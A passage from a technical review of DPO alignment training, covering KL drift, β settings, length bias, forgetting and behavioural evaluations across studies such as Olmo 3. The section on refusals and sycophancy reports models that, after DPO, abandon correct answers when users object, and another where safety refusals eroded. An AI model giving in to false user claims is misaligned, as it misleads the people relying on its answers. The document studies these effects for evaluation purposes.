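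The fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the advice about the KL budget still rests mainly on the theory. Best-of-N with N = 8,192 corresponds to only about 8 nats, so the experiment couldn't test larger budgets. Aouad and colleagues obtained similar results by reweighting samples towards higher rewards, which approximates the optimal KL-penalised policy. They didn't train any policies and leave that to future work. Their upper limit covers policies that learn directly from comparisons, as DPO's do, but whether DPO's best KL grows in this way is untested.

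### Where the studies agree

Tang et al. and Rafailov et al. found that quality first rises and then falls as KL increases, and Liu et al. found the same pattern as β decreases. These studies used different models, datasets and judges, so the decline is hard to attribute to any one of them. In Huang et al.'s tests of χPO, DPO's win rate collapsed at a small β, which is consistent with this pattern. The sentiment experiment in the original DPO paper is the main one that did not report a decline, but it was poorly suited to detecting one.

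Within one method, KL appears to be a better guide to quality than β, since Tang and colleagues could reach the same point on the curve of quality against KL with different combinations of β and training time. KL is not enough to compare different methods, because policies can move equally far from the reference model in better or worse directions. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL, and ε-DPO had higher win rates than TR-DPO.

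These results don't prove that drift itself causes the decline, because smaller β and longer training also change what the policy learns from the pairs, in addition to raising KL. HyPO comes closer to a direct test, because its added KL penalty lowered KL and raised win rates.

### Why the best β and KL do not transfer

The studies differ far more on the best β than on the shape of the curve.

| Experiment | Reference model | Judge | Best β for DPO |
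|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, relabelled summaries | Starting model | 11B preference model | About 1 or 10 |
| Tang and colleagues, original labels | Starting model | PaLM 2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral | Starting model | GPT-4 | 0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, Tulu 2 | Starting model | GPT-4 | 0.02 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral | Mistral Instruct v0.2 | GPT-4 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Tulu 2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct | GPT-4 | 1 |

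Part of the reason is that the groups trained for different numbers of updates and at different learning rates. Tang and colleagues ran 20,000 updates, Liu and colleagues ran about 6,000 over three epochs, and the Pythia runs had about 720. Tang and colleagues also used a learning rate at least 20 times that of the Pythia runs, though the optimisers differed. A policy that trains for longer or takes larger steps moves further from the reference model at the same β, so it may need a larger β to stop near the same KL. Agreement between labellers also matters, because it determines the margin that minimises the loss.

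The best KL is easier to compare across experiments than the best β, but it still depends on response length, so a KL limit taken from short summaries could be far too strict for longer chat answers.

The point at which quality peaks can also depend on the judge. Tang and colleagues used the same model for labels and evaluation. In the Pythia experiments, humans labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so a policy could score lower by following human preferences that differ from GPT-4's judgements. Other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy, might start to fall earlier or later than the win rate does.

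### Small models and current ones

None of these experiments applied DPO to a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the Pythia models were weak by the standards of 2024. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger models. Their results suggest that over-optimisation is milder in larger models, but the range from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters is too narrow to show whether it disappears in models 10 or 100 times larger.

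There are reasons to expect that it doesn't. The DPO loss leaves responses outside the data unconstrained at any model size, and a larger model can fit the pairs more closely. Kruzhilov's 2026 experiments on more recent small models also found that policies with nearly the same loss but different KL had very different win rates. But a stronger starting model may generalise better from the same pairs, so it could move further before quality falls.

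The settings from the 2023 and 2024 experiments are therefore poor choices for a current model, but a developer can run a similar sweep on it. The flat top of the curve suggests that a coarse search is enough to find a good KL. The search over β should be finer at the low end, where Tulu 2 went from its best score to degenerate text within a factor of four in β. It should also include checkpoints from early in the first epoch, where the best Pythia policies often appeared.

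## Behavioural checks and what model developers report

Many developers test what a trained model does instead of measuring its KL from the reference. One reason is that an average KL can hide a harmful change on a few prompts. Suppose DPO moves a model 50 nats from the reference on 1 prompt in 1,000 and doesn't change its answers to the rest. The average KL rises by only 0.05 nats. If the developer suspects a problem with that kind of prompt, a few dozen targeted questions would reveal it.

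KL can also be large when nothing important has changed. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* gives the example of "Hi there" and "Good morning to you", which mean nearly the same thing but look very different as tokens. "Hit there" looks almost identical to "Hi there" but means something else.

Behavioural tests cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to test, while measuring KL doesn't require guessing what might have gone wrong.

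### Capability benchmarks before and after DPO

The most common check is to run the same benchmarks on the model before and after DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, gives results for its reasoning models after each stage of post-training (SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning). The table gives some of the scores before and after DPO.

| Benchmark | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO |
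|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v3 (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
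| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 65.8 | 67.7 |

DPO improved coding and competition maths, but both models got worse at following precise instructions, and the smaller one lost 2 points on MATH. Evaluation noise probably doesn't explain these drops. The developers ran each benchmark three times on 14 models and found an average standard deviation of 0.88 points for IFEval and 0.25 for MATH. These figures only measure the noise from re-evaluating the same model, so a second DPO run might not have lost the same abilities.

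Reinforcement learning later raised the IFEval score to 89.0 for the larger model and 88.2 for the smaller one. Comparing only the SFT model with the final one would therefore have missed the earlier fall, which is why testing after every stage matters here.

The training logs are also a poor guide to drift in a run like this, because the preference pairs didn't come from the reference model. Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen responses and the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, so the logged rewards can't be converted into an estimate of forward KL. The developers found that further supervised training on Qwen 3 32B's responses made their model worse, whereas DPO on the contrast between the two models' responses improved it. Stopping DPO early was also important for performance. They tuned dataset size along with the learning rate, and tried out each candidate model by hand.

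### Response length

DPO tends to make responses longer, and judges often prefer longer responses, so a rising win rate may partly reflect length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries, using β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. They sampled 256 answers from each model.

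The chosen responses in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. But the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. A smaller β made them longer still.

To counter this, Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives the loss

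−log σ(β × margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

With α = 0.01, the added term lowers a pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.38 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and raises it to 0.62 if the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which length could explain the preference.

They followed one standard and one length-penalised run on the dialogues for two epochs at β = 0.1. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the standard run's answers had become almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate had peaked. After that, its answers kept getting longer and its KL kept growing, but its win rate did not improve. The penalised run improved steadily. Compared with the standard run, it finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL.

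Length and KL were only weakly correlated across their runs. Some length-penalised policies trained with a small β wrote answers no longer than those of a standard policy at β = 0.5, yet had a significantly higher KL and win rate. A developer who tracks average length can therefore catch verbosity, but not drift in general.

The preference data gave little warning of the problem. On stored responses, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On responses that the policies themselves had written, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward. In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression for each model size and checkpoint:

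log-ratio of a sampled response = γ × its length + error

Length explained more of the variation for smaller models and for policies that had stayed closer to the reference. One suggested explanation is that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or cannot move far from the reference.

However, some of this correlation would appear even in a policy with no preference for long answers, because log-ratios on the policy's own text tend to grow with length. Comparing the average length of both models' answers to the same prompts is a simpler test that avoids this problem.

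### Diversity of outputs

Reverse KL rises only a little when a policy stops producing some of the reference model's responses, so a loss of diversity needs its own test. One test is to sample pairs of responses to the same prompt and record how often the two match. In the first section's example, they would match 49% of the time for the reference model and 96% for the narrowed policy, although the narrowed policy's reverse KL was only 0.62 nats.

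Long answers almost never match word for word, so the comparison has to use a coarser feature, such as the method for solving a maths problem or the main recommendation in a piece of advice. Both models need the same sampling settings, because a lower temperature makes any model's answers more alike.

The results tables in *Olmo 3* do not include a measure of output diversity. The AIME scores average 32 attempts per problem, but they measure how often the model was right, not how many different solutions it found.

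### Refusals and sycophancy

Refusal tests should include harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the dangerous ones. The Olmo 3 reasoning models' combined safety scores rose slightly after DPO. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, by contrast, refusal rates fell as displacement undid much of the models' safety training. About 6% of the Olmo prompts came from safety datasets, which may have helped. But a combined score can stay level while one kind of refusal improves and another gets worse.

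Harmful changes can also come from preference pairs unrelated to the behaviour that changes. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study answered correctly at first, and challenged each answer with 11 different messages, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake".

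DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. An ordinary MMLU score couldn't have shown the change, because the model's first answers were all correct.

The training data contained no obvious examples of a model giving in to a false claim. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of these, and none of the 11 showed the behaviour. Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

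They tested this explanation by training 15 more models, each on responses from a different pair of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The most convincing test reversed the chosen and rejected labels on the original Qwen pairs, which reduced the trained model's sycophancy rate from 35% to 0.6%. The prompts and responses were identical, so the difference must come from the direction of the preference.

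Training on either set of labels moves the policy away from the reference model, so a developer couldn't use KL to determine which of the two models gives in to users. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs most associated with sycophancy had little effect, so filtering the data would not have been an easy fix.

DPO does not always increase sycophancy, however. In Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the same institute, the rate fell slightly at the DPO stage, but the rate more than doubled when the researchers regenerated the training responses with the two Qwen models. Six related losses, including IPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO.

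### Win rate against the reference model

Comparing the policy's answers with the reference model's directly measures whether the drift was worthwhile. An unchanged policy would win 50% of the time, so a win rate clearly above that is an improvement in the judge's view. Tang and colleagues made this comparison with PaLM 2 as the judge. Rafailov and colleagues compared policies with responses from the dataset instead, as did Park and colleagues. A 45% win rate against those responses could be a clear improvement or a decline, depending on the reference model's win rate against the same responses.

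Small changes require many prompts. It takes about 1,100 of them for a 53% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

The judge's biases are harder to remove. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a response. Length-controlled win rates correct for some of this bias, but they still measure only what the judge detects. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 9.5 points, while its IFEval score fell by 3.3.

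### Does KL predict forgetting?

Benchmarks can only detect the loss of abilities that they test. A KL measurement on the training task would add useful information if it predicted forgetting elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor*, but the R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes for forward KL comes from a toy experiment with images. They trained a small three-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. The network still answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different policies could solve the task perfectly. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

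| Measure of change | R² in the toy experiment |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, so a developer who has already measured reverse KL would gain little from switching. In the language-model experiments, which trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, forward KL predicted forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks with an R² of 0.71. KL is still a useful predictor at that level, but it leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained and can't show which abilities a model has lost.

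In the toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of correct labels was closest in KL to the starting model and used it for supervised training. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had caused less than ordinary supervised training. The result supports the view that KL is more than a by-product of the training method.

They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the policy's own samples. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. The closest policy that is always correct keeps only the model's correct answers, in their original proportions, and its reverse KL from the model is log 4, or 1.39 nats. Supervised training that makes the model always give one particular correct answer, to which it had given a probability of e^(−30), would reach the same accuracy but move the model 30 nats.

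The study compared two reinforcement learning methods with SFT and SimPO, but didn't include DPO. SimPO is closely related to DPO and also learns from pairs of responses, but it has no reference model. On the science questions, SimPO, like SFT, moved further from the starting model than the reinforcement learning methods did at the same accuracy, and it forgot more. DPO also trains on stored responses, so it probably has the same disadvantage. But DPO's loss uses the reference model and a different scale, and SimPO was tested on only one task, so neither the amount of forgetting nor the R² can be applied directly to DPO.

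### DPO settings in published recipes

Published DPO recipes are hard to compare by β because developers use two versions of the loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes both. The standard loss adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. The length-normalised loss divides this sum by the number of tokens:

−log σ(β × [chosen log-ratio / chosen length − rejected log-ratio / rejected length])

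Several open-model recipes now use length-normalised DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares it with standard DPO and SimPO, and reports that only the length-normalised loss improved on the starting checkpoint overall. By contrast, *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first OLMo model, lists β = 0.1, a common setting for the standard loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes runs by outside researchers on several open models, including SmolLM3, with settings taken from the developers' papers.

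| Recipe | Loss | Reported settings |
|---|---|---|
| *OLMo* | DPO | β = 0.1, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, three epochs |
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | Length-normalised DPO | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Tulu 3*, 70B | Length-normalised DPO | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷, larger batches |
| *Olmo 3* | Length-normalised DPO | β = 5, one epoch, learning rate chosen by a sweep |
| SmolLM3, outside run | Length-normalised DPO | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

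If both responses in a pair have T tokens, the length-normalised loss at β = 5 is the same as the standard loss at β = 5/T. A length-normalised β of 5 is therefore usually not 50 times as strict as a standard β of 0.1.

| Tokens in each response | Equivalent β in the standard loss |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 |

The restraint therefore loosens as responses get longer. If 95% of labellers prefer one response, the length-normalised loss at β = 5 is lowest at 0.59 nats per token, or 294 nats over 500 tokens. The standard loss at β = 0.1 is lowest at 29 nats. The Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per response during reinforcement learning. If their DPO responses were similarly long, the loss would have put almost no limit on total drift, though a small learning rate and early stopping can still keep a policy close to the reference.

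The difference between ordinary and length-normalised DPO is easy to miss. *When Data is the Algorithm* wrongly describes the ordinary DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized", although its runs did use the length-normalised version. A developer who copies β from a published recipe also has to use the same form of the loss.

The stage-by-stage results for the Olmo 3 reasoning models cover maths, coding, reasoning, knowledge, chat, instruction following and safety, but not KL. KL can't be worked out from the settings either. However, the SFT and DPO models are public, so outside researchers can measure the KL between them, just as Blank and colleagues measured their sycophancy.

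### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Several recent reinforcement learning recipes have dropped the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* explains that removing it lets the policy change more freely and did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. In his lecture, Lambert lists three cases from 2026. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi K3 recipe has neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

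He adds that in long tasks with many tool calls, a mismatch between the policy being trained and the one that generated the samples is a more urgent problem than drift from the starting model. The mismatch arises because generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities, and because some responses come from older weights. In TMax, instability grew once a task took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5. Newer methods therefore limit the mismatch, some by ignoring tokens on which the two policies differ too much.

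These reasons apply only partly to DPO. In reinforcement learning, the policy's new responses are scored during training, so if it starts to produce bad answers, the reward can make them less likely again. DPO receives no feedback on responses outside its dataset. Reinforcement learning also seems to stay fairly close to the starting model without a penalty, as it did in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. DPO lacks this tendency because it doesn't train on its own samples. Developers can also drop the penalty and still measure KL, as in the public run that logged it at β = 0.

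The recipes weaken the case for treating a high KL as a fault in itself. If a model can drift far during reinforcement learning and still improve, a large distance after DPO may be harmless too. That distance matters even less if DPO is only an intermediate stage and the developer tests the final model thoroughly.

A later training stage doesn't necessarily repair the damage. Reinforcement learning more than restored the Olmo reasoning models' ability to follow instructions, which its rewards tested directly. But in the Olmo 3 Instruct model, the sycophancy that appeared during DPO persisted at about the same rate after reinforcement learning.
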